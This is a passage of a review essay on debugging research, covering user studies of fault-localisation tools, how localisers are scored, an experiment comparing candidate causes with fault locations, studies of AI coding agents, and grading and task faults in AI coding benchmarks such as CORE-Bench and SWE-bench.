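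The students jumped around the list, skipping ten places at a time on average and reversing direction about ten times each. Designers of such tools usually assume that people will read the list from the top down. Many of the students reported scanning it for a statement that would confirm a hypothesis they already had about the cause. On Tetris, for example, they could look for words like "rotation" and ignore the drawing code.

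The tool may also have led to better repairs. The fault was in the setting for how many orientations the square block has. Quite a few students without the tool left that setting alone and changed the rotation code until the block stopped rising, but nobody with the tool did this.

A few years later, Xia, Bao and colleagues reported a much larger benefit in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*. Their title is a reply to a study by Xie and colleagues, in which a localisation tool seemed to slightly weaken students' ability to find faults in toy programs of 17 to 500 lines. Xia and colleagues recruited 36 professional developers with three or four years' experience and used 16 real bugs from four Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Each developer received four bugs, each with a failing test but no written description.

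The researchers simulated the localisation tools in this study. They knew where the faults were, so they shuffled the statements that ran in the tests and placed the faulty ones near the top of the list. The "accurate" tool ranked the faulty statements among the first five, and the "mediocre" tool ranked them sixth to tenth. A third group of participants had no list.

| Group | Bugs fixed, of 48 attempts | Average time for a successful fix |
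|---|---|---|
| Accurate list | 98% | 11.38 minutes |
| Mediocre list | 94% | 16.35 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26.45 minutes |

All the differences in time were statistically significant. The averages exclude failed attempts, including 11 in the group without a list, so they probably understate how much time the lists saved. But each group had only 12 people. The reported significance is too strong for groups that small, so the tests must have counted each repaired bug separately, even though some developers are faster than others.

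The two experiments are compatible. Xia and colleagues point out that Parnin and Orso moved one fault from a very bad position in the list to one that was still bad, and people may have stopped trusting the list in either case. The NanoXML bug also came with a record of which functions were running when the program failed, so students without the tool already had somewhere to start. Xia and colleagues' developers worked on much larger programs with few clues to where the fault was. Their experiment is good evidence that a reliable short list of locations would save professionals time, but no existing tool produced the lists they used. A real localiser sometimes puts the fault in 2nd place and sometimes in 400th, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test tools whose quality fluctuates.

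### Recognising the fault

Most research on fault localisation assumes that a programmer who looks at the faulty statement will see what is wrong with it, which Parnin and Orso call "perfect bug understanding". They tested this assumption with the ten students whose logs showed them clicking on the faulty statement. If it were true, the students should have stopped using the tool then. Only one did, and the other nine continued for another ten minutes on average. The students spent 61% of their time with the tool after first seeing the fault.

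Some of them may have suspected the right statement and kept checking, like the novice in Vessey's study who found the error and then spent 25 minutes confirming it. Either way, seeing the line wasn't enough, and neither was knowing the location for one of Alaboudi and LaToza's programmers.

The assumption holds better for some bugs than for others. Katz and Anderson's students could usually repair a slip as soon as they found it. One of Xia and colleagues' bugs was nearly as simple. A statistical function gave wrong answers when a certain dimension was odd, because the code contained "dim / 2" and Java discards the remainder when dividing whole numbers. All three developers with the accurate list fixed this bug, in about 7, 8 and 16 minutes, while all three without a list failed.

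One of the three who failed had correctly suspected that some operation was losing precision, but the program was full of arithmetic and the developer couldn't tell which operation it was. A developer who had the list paused the program at the second-ranked statement, saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction, and understood the bug at once.

Of the 24 developers in the study who had a list, 23 paused the program at the first few statements on it, ran the failing test and inspected the values. Xia and colleagues agree with Parnin and Orso that a list doesn't give developers a perfect understanding of the bug, but think it helps because developers guess at faulty statements anyway, and a good list means fewer wrong guesses. In *Enlightened Debugging*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) also considered the usual assumptions about developers unrealistic, and designed an interactive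 localiser that uses the programmer's feedback.

### What localisation scores measure

Researchers usually evaluate localisers without involving programmers. They take a program with a known fault, find the faulty statement's position in the localiser's ranked list, and divide that position by the number of statements in the program. The result, called the EXAM score, is the share of the program someone would inspect to reach the fault if they read the list in order.

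Liu, Fei and colleagues reported results in a similar form in *Statistical Debugging* (2006). For 68 of 130 faults in a standard set of small programs, their method led to the fault within the first 10% of the code, while two rival methods did so for 52 and 34. Ten percent is about 50 lines in one of those programs, which has 507 lines, but it would be 10,000 lines in a program of 100,000. Parnin and Orso's NanoXML fault was in 83rd place, within the top 2% of its program, and several students gave up on the list because it contained so many false leads. Xia and colleagues found that about three-quarters of their developers checked the first five statements in order, but only a third continued in order to the sixth. If a fault in a large program fell from 5th place to 50th, the list could therefore become useless to most people while its EXAM score hardly changed.

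Comparisons between localisers also depend on the faults used. Researchers had mostly tested localisers on artificial faults, which are easy to produce in bulk by changing a plus to a minus or deleting a condition. Pearson and colleagues checked ten published claims that one method beats another, using 3,242 artificial faults and 323 real ones from the same programs. The artificial faults supported seven of the claims. On the real faults, four claims were reversed and the other six differences were insignificant.

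Metallaxis, a mutation-based localisation method, had the best average EXAM score on artificial faults, but every spectrum-based method beat it on real ones. This can happen because mutation-based methods make small changes to each statement and check whether the test results change. If someone planted the fault by turning a plus into a minus, one of those changes will turn it back and every failing test will pass, which identifies the faulty line. Almost no real faults disappear after one such change.

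Pearson and colleagues cite figures that 76% of real fixes involve more than one statement and 30% consist of adding code. When code is missing, as in Vessey's sales report, there is no faulty statement to rank, so they worked out by hand where a programmer could have inserted the fix and accepted any of those places. They also tried different standards of success for faults that span several statements. Among 156 variants of the established methods, the best average score was 0.040 if finding any one faulty statement was enough, 0.088 if half had to be found, and 0.191 if all did. In a program of 10,000 statements, those scores correspond to roughly the 400th, 880th and 1,910th places in the list.

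In *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization*, Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues (2023) examined three common shortcuts in scoring. Researchers may stop counting at the first faulty statement, treat the location of the fix as the location of the fault, or assume that the fault occupies a single location. Soremekun and colleagues call the first shortcut "perfect bug understanding", a narrower use of the term than Parnin and Orso's. In one of their examples, a mail program writes past the end of a block of memory. Its developers could stop the overflow by lowering a limit in line 6, but the underlying fault is in line 3, which reserves too little memory. A localiser that points to line 6 gets full marks if researchers score it against that fix.

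Soremekun and colleagues found that 55% of experiments in the literature they surveyed used at least one of these shortcuts. They tested 19 localisation methods on 352 bugs in C programs and found that the shortcuts made the methods look up to 38% more effective. Of the 76 professional developers they asked, 83% considered the assumptions unsuitable. The developers were describing which diagnoses they prefer, so their answers don't show how much time a more complete diagnosis would save.

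### AI agents that find the faulty line

AI models have recently become extremely good at one version of this task. For *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) took 144 short Python programs that solve programming puzzles and planted 610 faults in them, one at a time. Each fault changed a single line, for example by making a number off by one, using the wrong variable or replacing "or" with "and". In October 2026, they gave the faulty programs to agents based on three models: OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Qwen 3.8, whose weights anyone can download. Each agent received the puzzle's description and the code, and had to name the line most likely to be wrong.

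Without running any code, the agents found 98.2% (Luna), 98.8% (Qwen) and 99.9% (Sol) of the faults. Daxerer and colleagues then rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, partly to make them look less like code the models might have seen in training. Accuracy fell only slightly, to between 96.7% and 99.9%. In an earlier study they cite, models mostly from about March 2025 missed 78% of the faults they had previously located once the code was rewritten. However, the programs in that study were longer, averaging 250 lines.

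Some of the rewritten programs contained conditions with two negations that cancel out, which look odd but work correctly. In those programs, about 70% of Luna's and Qwen's new errors consisted of blaming one of these conditions, although running the code shows that they are harmless. When Daxerer and colleagues told the agents to gather evidence with a debugger, Luna and Qwen avoided more than 60% of their errors on the rewritten programs. Luna gained 2.1 percentage points but used about 27 times as many tokens, and Qwen gained 1.3 points with about 15 times as many. Sol had almost no errors left to avoid. When using the debugger was optional, the agents hardly ever stepped through a program with it. Sol and Qwen mostly just ran the code on a few inputs, and Luna usually answered after only reading the code.

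The agents could also generally say what was wrong. Daxerer and colleagues checked a sample of 60 answers that named the exact line, and in 59 of them the agent's explanation identified the planted fault. For bugs like these, finding the line and understanding the bug almost always go together, as they did for Katz and Anderson's students. The agents had an advantage over a spectrum-based tool, which uses only the record of passed and failed tests, because they could compare the code with a precise written description of what it was supposed to do.

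The result applies to very short programs, typically 8 lines long in the easy group and 19 in the hard one before the researchers planted any faults. Every faulty program had one fault, on one line, and the faults were artificial, the kind that misled earlier researchers about which localisers work best. Daxerer and colleagues say that their findings don't carry over directly to programs spread over many files, incomplete specifications or faults that span several statements. The original puzzles may also have been in the models' training data. The researchers told every agent that the program contained exactly one injected bug, whereas someone investigating a real failure doesn't know in advance how many bugs there are.

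## The experiment that compared candidate causes with fault locations

User studies of fault localisation usually compare programmers who have a list of possible fault locations with programmers who don't. In their 2020 experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza also gave developers candidate causes, to compare the value of knowing why a program fails with the value of knowing where. The result is usually summarised as candidate causes making developers six times more likely to fix a bug. That figure comes from 20 people and three tiny programs, and it doesn't mean that developers fixed six times as many bugs.

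### Three developers in search of an idea

Before the experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza watched recordings of three professional developers who stream their work on open-source projects. One was building a search engine for Reddit when a data-storage library produced an error. The developer guessed that the library needed the file type, found nothing about that in the documentation, searched Google for the error message and tried a fix from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The error came back, and the developer stopped for the day. The next video showed that the cause was a wrong value in a call to the library.

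Another developer spent half an hour on a confirmation dialog with buttons that didn't work. The developer suspected the program should use functions that run in the background, but switching to them changed nothing. Judging by the project's history, the program lacked a call to a function that the developer had not looked up.

The third developer couldn't get a face-detection program to build, and spent about 20 minutes trying ideas from Stack Overflow, such as looking for typos and changing compilers. Then two viewers suggested that the program wasn't linking to its image library correctly. The developer searched for "link to openCv" and soon found the fix. The developer had been able to use the same websites from the start, but hadn't known what to search for.

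The researchers chose recordings in which someone searched the web while debugging, so these three cases can't show how often developers get stuck like this. But the face-detection developer fixed a bug after other people supplied the hypothesis, and the experiment tested whether supplying hypotheses helps developers more generally.

### Three programs, three stages and two kinds of help

The 20 participants came from a graduate course in software engineering, and many worked full time as developers. The participants' industrial experience ranged from none to 20 years, with a median of two. Their median score on a nine-question test of the relevant web technologies was four. Five other people had tried out the materials beforehand.

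Each participant debugged three web programs taken from Stack Overflow questions. In every program, the bug was a misuse of an API, the set of functions that a library or browser offers to programmers. The candidate causes came with instructions for testing them, and these instructions turned out to be important.

| Program | The bug | Correct candidate cause and its test | Incorrect candidate cause |
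|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden element (37 lines) | The code asks the browser for certain page elements, receives a collection and treats it as a single element. | The code uses the wrong function or misuses it. Remember that this function returns a collection that the code has to loop through. | The code sets the wrong visibility property. |
| Image switcher (36 lines) | The function that handles a click has lost its link to the component it should change. | The code doesn't bind `this`, the word that supplies the link. Check for something like `callback.bind(this)`. | The code doesn't create the component's initial state. |
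| Moving figure (45 lines) | The code passes a wrong position to the animation function. | The code sets the new position incorrectly. Check that the value is right and in pixels, such as 15px. | The code doesn't connect a function to the click. |

Participants worked on each program in three timed stages. For the first 7 minutes, they could use the faulty program and see a picture of the correct result, but not the code. For the next 10 minutes, they could read the code and documentation without running or editing anything. In the last 20 minutes, they could edit and run the program. At every stage, they had to write down their hypotheses and how they would test them, so the researchers could record ideas before anyone could test and discard them. Nobody could use the internet.

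Each participant worked on one program without help, one with two possible fault locations and one with two candidate causes. The researchers rotated these conditions so that each program appeared with each kind of help. Participants received the help with the code in the second stage. It always listed an incorrect item first and a correct one second, to imitate a tool that is good but not perfect.

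Alaboudi and LaToza prepared the candidate causes and fault locations without a tool. They wrote the correct causes by summarising Stack Overflow answers and removing details of the particular program. For the incorrect causes, they found questions that described similar symptoms with a different cause. They then identified the lines of code that each candidate cause pointed to and used those lines as the fault locations.

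### What developers thought of without help

In the 20 sessions without help, participants had written 27 hypotheses by the end of the first stage, of which 3 (11%) were correct. After reading the code they had 35, of which 9 (26%) were correct. By the end they had 38, of which 15 (39%) were correct. Participants wrote a median of two hypotheses per bug, although the researchers had asked for as many as possible.

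The 39% figure understates how well the developers did. The 15 correct hypotheses came from 15 different sessions, so developers eventually wrote down the right cause in three-quarters of the 20 sessions, but they fixed the bug in only 11.

Across all 60 sessions, with or without help, participants who had a correct hypothesis by the end of the second stage had about five times the odds of fixing the bug as those who did not (p = 0.01). Still, 6 of the 20 failures were by participants with a correct hypothesis. One of them understood that the page elements "are in an array" but changed an irrelevant part of the code. In the hidden-element program, a developer could know the cause and have only 37 lines to search, but still not know how to write the fix.

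The link between an early correct hypothesis and a later fix partly reflects participants' debugging skill. Alaboudi and LaToza adjusted for the program, years of experience and test scores, but a nine-question test can't measure everything that makes someone good at both diagnosing and repairing a bug. The 60 sessions also include the 20 in which the researchers supplied the correct hypothesis.

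### Six times what?

These are the numbers of participants who fixed each bug.

| Help | Hidden element | Image switcher | Moving figure | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Fault locations | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Candidate causes | 5 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The "six times" figure is an odds ratio, and odds are successes divided by failures. The 80% success rate with candidate causes is about one and a half times the 55% rate without help. The odds of a fix were 11 to 9 (1.22) without help, 13 to 7 (1.86) with fault locations, and 16 to 4 (4) with candidate causes. The odds with candidate causes were therefore about 3.3 times the odds without help and about 2.2 times the odds with fault locations.

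Alaboudi and LaToza report an odds ratio of 6.24 (p = 0.03) because they used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds while holding the others fixed. Comparing only people who worked on the same program, using the standard Mantel-Haenszel method, raises the odds ratio for candidate causes against no help from 3.3 to 4.7. Adjusting for experience and knowledge presumably accounts for the rest of the increase, and these adjustments are acceptable. A developer with a 55% chance of fixing a bug unaided would have about an 88% chance with odds 6.24 times as high.

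The estimate is also very imprecise. From the standard error in the paper, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 35, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the totals in the table, gives p ≈ 0.18 for candidate causes against no help and p ≈ 0.48 for candidate causes against locations. This is only a rough check, because the test treats the sessions as if they came from different people. Each participant did one session in each condition, and ignoring that can make the test too cautious. The regression, in contrast, may overstate the benefit, because it estimates about half a dozen effects from a dataset with only 20 failures, and odds ratios from so little data tend to be too large.

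Accounts differ on what the sixfold figure compares candidate causes with. The paper says "the other groups", while Alaboudi's doctoral dissertation, *Hypothesis-Based Debuggers* (2023), describes the same experiment as showing a sixfold improvement over a fault localisation tool. But the regression has separate terms for locations and candidate causes, so the baseline is the sessions without help. Locations had an odds ratio of 1.4 (p = 0.64) against that baseline. Dividing the odds ratio for candidate causes, 6.24, by 1.4 gives an adjusted ratio of about 4.5 for causes against locations, for which the paper reports no significance test. LaToza's 2023 lecture slides cite the same paper for a figure of over 16 times, without explaining the difference.

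Much of the advantage of candidate causes over locations comes from the hidden-element program, where five of six people succeeded with causes and two of six with locations. On the image switcher, the success rates were 63% with causes and 67% with locations. In total, the advantage is three more successful sessions out of 20.

Locations may still help. Alaboudi and LaToza found no evidence that they did, but a moderate benefit could easily go undetected with only 20 sessions per condition, and people with locations fixed two more bugs than people without help. However, only 12 of the 20 people with locations had written down a correct hypothesis by the end, compared with 15 of the 20 without help. At least one person must therefore have fixed a bug without stating its cause correctly.

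Alaboudi and LaToza were surprised that candidate causes predicted success better than years of experience did. This depends on the units. Each year of experience multiplied the odds of success by 1.14, so by the model's own arithmetic 14 years would multiply them by about 6.3, the same as two candidate causes. (That is still an impressive return on a few sentences of text.)

Candidate causes didn't make successful developers noticeably faster. The median time to fix the hidden element was 24 minutes with causes, 16.6 with locations and 28 without help. For the image switcher, the medians were 18.1, 25.3 and 13.5 minutes, respectively. Some of these medians are based on only two people, and the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.61). Developers still had to understand the candidate cause, connect it to the code and read about the API.

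### Why these programs favoured candidate causes

Knowing a fault's location saves a programmer from searching for it, but a program of 36 to 45 lines has very little to search. Alaboudi and LaToza acknowledge that locations might help more in larger programs. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, professionals fixed far more bugs when they had an accurate list of locations, and the programs had at least 22,000 lines.

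In a program this short, a candidate cause also largely reveals the fault's location. Someone who reads that the click function is missing its link will look at the line that connects the function to the click, and there may be only one such line. One participant complained that the candidate causes gave no position, but added that they could find it "after I thought for a while". People with candidate causes therefore had something close to both kinds of help.

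The test instructions are a bigger problem. For the image switcher, they included `callback.bind(this)`, which is nearly the repair itself. For the hidden element, they said that the code has to loop through the collection, which describes the repair. So the experiment compared a group that received an explanation, a test and a strong hint about the fix with a group that received only the right line numbers, and it can't separate the effects of the explanation, the test and the hint. A version that gave the candidate causes without the hints would be much more informative.

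How much a fault location helps also depends on the bug. A developer who doesn't know that a browser function returns a collection can look at the faulty line and see nothing wrong. One participant with fault locations said that when they had no clue, more feedback, "like perhaps the correct syntax", would have helped. With the slips in Katz and Anderson's study, by contrast, the hard part was finding the line.

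All this makes the result quite believable, but narrow. When a program is short and the programmer lacks a piece of knowledge, a sentence that supplies it unsurprisingly helps more than a line number.

### Receiving a hypothesis and thinking of one

Participants in all three conditions had to write hypotheses at every stage, and the conditions differed in what the researchers gave them. No group simply read the code and started working, so the experiment doesn't test whether programmers should start by forming hypotheses.

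A programmer who follows the advice to write down possible causes is, if anything, in the position of the group without help, which fixed the fewest bugs. That group's low success rate doesn't show that writing hypotheses is harmful, since nobody knows how the same people would have done without it. But these developers found it hard to come up with correct hypotheses. About one in nine of those they wrote before seeing the code was correct, whereas half of those on the researchers' lists were, and the lists always contained the true cause.

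Lists of candidate causes that good are hard to get. The researchers could write theirs because they already had the answers from Stack Overflow. A colleague who has seen the bug before could also write one, or a tool with a large enough collection of old bugs. Someone facing a new kind of failure has only their own ideas. To test whether writing hypotheses helps in that case, an experiment would have to assign some developers to write them and let others debug as they liked.

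### Tools that supply hypotheses

Alaboudi and LaToza proposed collecting explanations of fixed bugs and offering them to developers who encounter similar ones. *Helping Developers Find Debugging Hypotheses Using General Bug Descriptions and Code Analysis* describes a 2020 prototype, an extension for Chrome's developer tools that lists relevant hypotheses. The prototype became the debugger Hypothesizer, which Alaboudi built and tested for the dissertation. Hypothesizer automatically gathers information about the defect, ranks candidate causes by relevance and gives a step-by-step plan for testing each one.

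In Alaboudi's evaluation, developers fixed significantly more defects with Hypothesizer than with traditional debuggers and Stack Overflow. This is better evidence about tools than the 2020 experiment, because a program selected the hypotheses. But Hypothesizer also collects evidence and plans the tests, so a developer could benefit from it without gaining much from the hypotheses. The evaluation also didn't compare hypotheses with fault locations, as the 2020 experiment did.

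A tool of this kind needs a large stock of hypotheses. In *Using large language models to author debugging hypotheses*, Crigger, Fu and colleagues (2023) tried to produce one with ChatGPT and Phind, an AI search tool for programmers. Both easily wrote in the required format and filled in several parts of a hypothesis, but they had trouble combining information and made mistakes that people had to correct. That finding is now mostly of historical interest, because the agents that Daxerer and colleagues tested in October 2026 explained the planted fault correctly in 59 of 60 sampled answers, though the programs were very short.

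*AutoSD*, which Kang and colleagues built in 2023, has a language model carry out Zeller's scientific debugging. The model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment. The experiment is either a command to inspect a value in the running program or a small edit followed by a test. Ordinary software runs it and returns the real result, and the model then decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. The model can go through this loop up to three times before it writes a repair.

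The loop hardly changed how many bugs the model fixed. Kang and colleagues compared AutoSD with the same model asked directly for a repair, allowing ten attempts per bug. AutoSD fixed 187 of 200 artificial bugs, and the direct approach fixed 177. On two sets of real Java bugs, AutoSD fixed 76 and 113, while the direct approach fixed 87 and 110. Across all three sets, the totals were 376 for AutoSD and 374 for the direct approach. The system already had the faulty function in every case, so the experiment tested whether adding hypotheses helps a 2023 model when the fault's location is known.

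Real experiments did improve the loop's success rate. When the researchers let the model invent the results instead of running the code, the share of individual attempts that passed the tests fell from 73% to 63%. The model could also signal that it had finished debugging, but this signal predicted success only when the experiments were real. Attempts that carried it were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass with real results and 11 points less likely with invented ones.

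Kang and colleagues also studied whether AutoSD's record of hypotheses and experiments helps people judge a proposed repair. Fourteen students and six professional developers each reviewed six repairs, three of them with AutoSD's explanation, and decided whether each was correct. Reviewers took about as long with explanations as without. They were more accurate with explanations on seven of the study's twelve repairs, including five of the six for real bugs, and less accurate on two.

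With 20 people split between two sets of repairs, only about five saw any given repair with its explanation, so a difference on a single repair means little. For one artificial bug, the reviewers who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. More than half of the students were satisfied with the tool, but only one of the six professionals was. Several professionals wanted explanations connected to the software's business purpose. The study is reasonable evidence that a tested hypothesis helps someone check a repair, which is a different task from finding the bug.

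Other debugging aids supply evidence and leave developers to form the hypothesis. Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2018) developed Causal Testing, which picks out runs of a program that are likely to reveal why it fails. It could be applied to 71% of the real defects they examined, and it could help developers find the root cause of 77% of those, or about 55% of the total. In a controlled experiment with 37 developers, it improved their ability to identify the cause.

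A plausible but wrong hypothesis can do harm. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) had programmers debug in an environment that can prove a program correct, so there was little doubt about whether a fix worked. On most measures, programmers without a language model did as well as or better than those with one. The exceptions were complete novices with simple bugs and experts in the programming language, who could use the model to reach the fix faster. Some of the model's suggestions looked reasonable but led people in a fruitless direction. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current models, so the balance has probably shifted. But a real tool may give its user only wrong ideas, a risk that participants in the 2020 experiment never faced.

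### The same comparison with AI agents

The closest newer comparison, *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026), tests AI agents instead of people. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tried to repair bugs in real software projects. The researchers gave it no extra help, the correct location, a description of the true cause, or both. The location is the function or other named piece of code that the reference repair changes. These are the percentages of bugs the agent fixed.

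| Set of bugs | No help | Location | Cause | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 73.4 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| The same 500, with location clues removed from the reports | 68.4 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, reports with images (480) | 33.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 | 42.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, larger and more scattered repairs (221) | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 |

The agent did better with causes than with locations on three of the four sets, which mostly agrees with the direction of the 2020 result, but the effect was smaller. The raw odds ratios for causes against no help lie between 1.1 and 1.4, compared with 3.3 for the people in the 2020 study. The agent ran only once on each bug in each condition, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs on the same 500 tasks can differ by several points. The 1.6-point lead for causes over locations on SWE-bench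 Verified could therefore be luck. On SWE-bench Pro, the lead for locations is only two bugs.

Giving the agent both the cause and the location worked best on three of the sets, and the gain was largest when the bug reports contained few clues about location. This fits the objection about short programs, because a location helps more when there is more searching to do. On every set, locations also reduced the tokens used for repair more than causes did. With the clues removed, for example, the agent used 39% fewer tokens with the location and 28% fewer with the cause.

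Still, the agents needed little help with the search. Shi and colleagues also tested six real localisation tools with three models, in 18 combinations. Success fell slightly in 17 of them, although none of the changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. Without any tool, the agents opened a file that needed changing in 89% to 99% of runs. For an agent that finds the right file anyway, debugging a large project may be similar to debugging a 37-line program.

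As in the 2020 experiment, the descriptions of causes were written with access to the answer. A model wrote them after being shown the correct repair, with instructions to leave out locations and directions for fixing the bug. Even if it followed those instructions perfectly, the descriptions may have revealed much about the repair, since a precise account of what is wrong often implies what to change.

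*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) shows that focusing on a suspected fault location can hinder repair. Jha took short, incorrect programs written by language models, used test results to find the most suspicious lines, removed those lines and asked the model to fill the gap. For comparison, the model also wrote a new solution from the original problem. On 177 faulty programs, 4.4% of the attempts to fill the gap succeeded, compared with 10.1% of the new solutions. In 48.9% of the attempts to fill the gap, the model reproduced the removed lines exactly. The procedure gave the model a suspicious location but no explanation of what was wrong there. No condition supplied a candidate cause, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped.

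*SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran et al., 2026) comes closer to separating the parts of a diagnosis. Its tool reads a bug report and the code, then produces a location, an explanation of that location, a root cause, an idea for a solution, notes on dependencies and advice about testing. When repair agents received these diagnoses, the share of bugs they fixed rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points across ten combinations of model and scaffold. Diagnoses taken from unrelated bugs made little difference, which suggests that the agents used the content and didn't just benefit from a longer prompt.

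In one of those combinations, the researchers removed the parts of the diagnosis one at a time. Success fell most when they removed the idea for a solution, while all the other reduced versions still did better than no diagnosis. This supports the suspicion about `callback.bind(this)`. Some of the apparent benefit of knowing a cause may come from a hint about the repair.

The quality of the diagnosis mattered even more. Tamoyan and colleagues had another model grade each diagnosis against the correct repair. In one combination of model and scaffold, good diagnoses raised the share of bugs fixed from 74.8% to 80.4%, while poor ones lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%. Investigators don't normally have the correct repair to grade against, so the researchers also built a checker that works without it. It accepted 281 of 499 diagnoses, and 79% of those were good when graded against the repair.

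## When a failed evaluation has a fault location

Shi and colleagues could read each bug's location off its reference repair, but a disappointing evaluation score comes with no such repair. Much of what goes wrong in an evaluation still has a location, because it lies outside the model, in code and text that people wrote. Failures inside the model may be harder to locate, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Huo and colleagues describe a milder form of this difficulty in agents, where an early misunderstanding can cause a failure many steps later and it is unclear which step is at fault.

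### Three conditions

A part of a system is the location of a failure, in the fullest sense, if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a standard for what that part should do.
2. Changing that part alone removes the failure.
3. No other part would do equally well.

Line 48 of the library catalogue seems to meet all three. A search should ignore capitals, but this line doesn't. Once a programmer corrects it, typing "turing" finds the biography, and there is no obvious reason to change anything else.

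The first condition separates a defect from the many things that work as they should but that the failure also depends on. The second is the test Zeller requires before accepting a cause. Evaluation results are rates, so here "removes" means that the rate returns to what it should be. The third excludes cases in which choosing a location amounts to choosing what to repair. Applying "equally well" takes some judgement, because deleting a failing test also makes the failure disappear.

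### Graders and tasks

CORE-Bench, on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, asks agents to rerun the code of published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark's developers split the later improvement into two steps. Replacing their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to 19 of 45 tasks, then 35 of 45, then 42 of 44. The scaffold therefore accounted for more of the gain than the grader did. (The leaderboard has no hand-checked score for the original run, so the split might look different if someone had corrected the grading first.)

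The grading was too strict because of how the developers set the range of accepted answers. They had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall 95% of the time. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. This fault can be located about as clearly as the one at line 48, because a grader should accept correct results, widening the interval makes it do so, and hardly anyone would prefer to train models to report more decimal places.

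The developers could have fixed the ambiguous tasks, like the Terminal-Bench one with the unstated file name, by changing either the task or the grader. Another task depended on a dataset at a web address that no longer worked. The fault was clearly in the environment, but the developers had no way to repair it, so they removed the task.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found the problems by trying another scaffold and examining the grading. The developers then checked the answers by hand. The grading faults had little effect at first because the best agents scored only about 20% when the developers built the benchmark, so few correct but unexpected answers reached the grader.

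OpenAI found similar faults on a larger scale in SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model a problem report from a real software project and grades its repair with tests the model can't see. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

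The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem report never mentioned, so a working repair failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't described in the report. One mathematical task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

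An engineer could fix that last task by removing the extra tests or by describing the other two bugs. OpenAI's labels for this category show how little separates these choices. In February 2026, OpenAI called it "wide tests", which places the fault in the grader, but a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, renamed it "underspecified prompts", which places the fault in the task.

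The later audit examined SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and classed 200 as broken. Engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to choose several categories for one task. Shi and colleagues used both benchmarks, so some of the repairs counted as failures in their experiment may have been correct.

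Anthropic gives another example of a mismatch between task and grader. Some tasks from the evaluation organisation METR told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so agents that followed the instructions failed. Anthropic advises evaluators to write a reference solution for each task and check that it passes. This provides the standard required by the first condition, because if a known good answer fails, the fault can't be in the model. Anthropic also recommends reading transcripts to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. It says a 0% pass rate over many attempts is most often a sign of a broken task.

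Switching to a different model can also make these failures disappear, because the new model may remember the answer, but the tests remain unfair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem report did not explicitly ask for. The model's visible reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history.

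### The scaffold

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 sixteen more successes on CORE-Bench, before any corrections to the grading. This suggests that CORE-Agent was at fault, as do the gains for Sonnet 4 (from 33% to 47%) and Sonnet 4.5 (from 44% to 62%), but Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, falling from 51% to 42%. The leaderboard lists only one run for each of these pairings, so Opus 4.1's drop of four tasks could easily be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain of sixteen is too large for that.

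CORE-Agent also let its developers compare many models under the same conditions, as they had intended. They had assumed that one scaffold would suit every model reasonably well. By their original standard, the 42% was a correct measurement of Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, though a poor guide to what the model could do.

Swapping scaffolds narrowed the search to a large collection of code and instructions, but the developers still don't know why Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code. They suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hinder stronger ones. Someone could check the instructions by deleting them and rerunning the tasks, but if the tuning is the cause, CORE-Agent may contain no faulty part.

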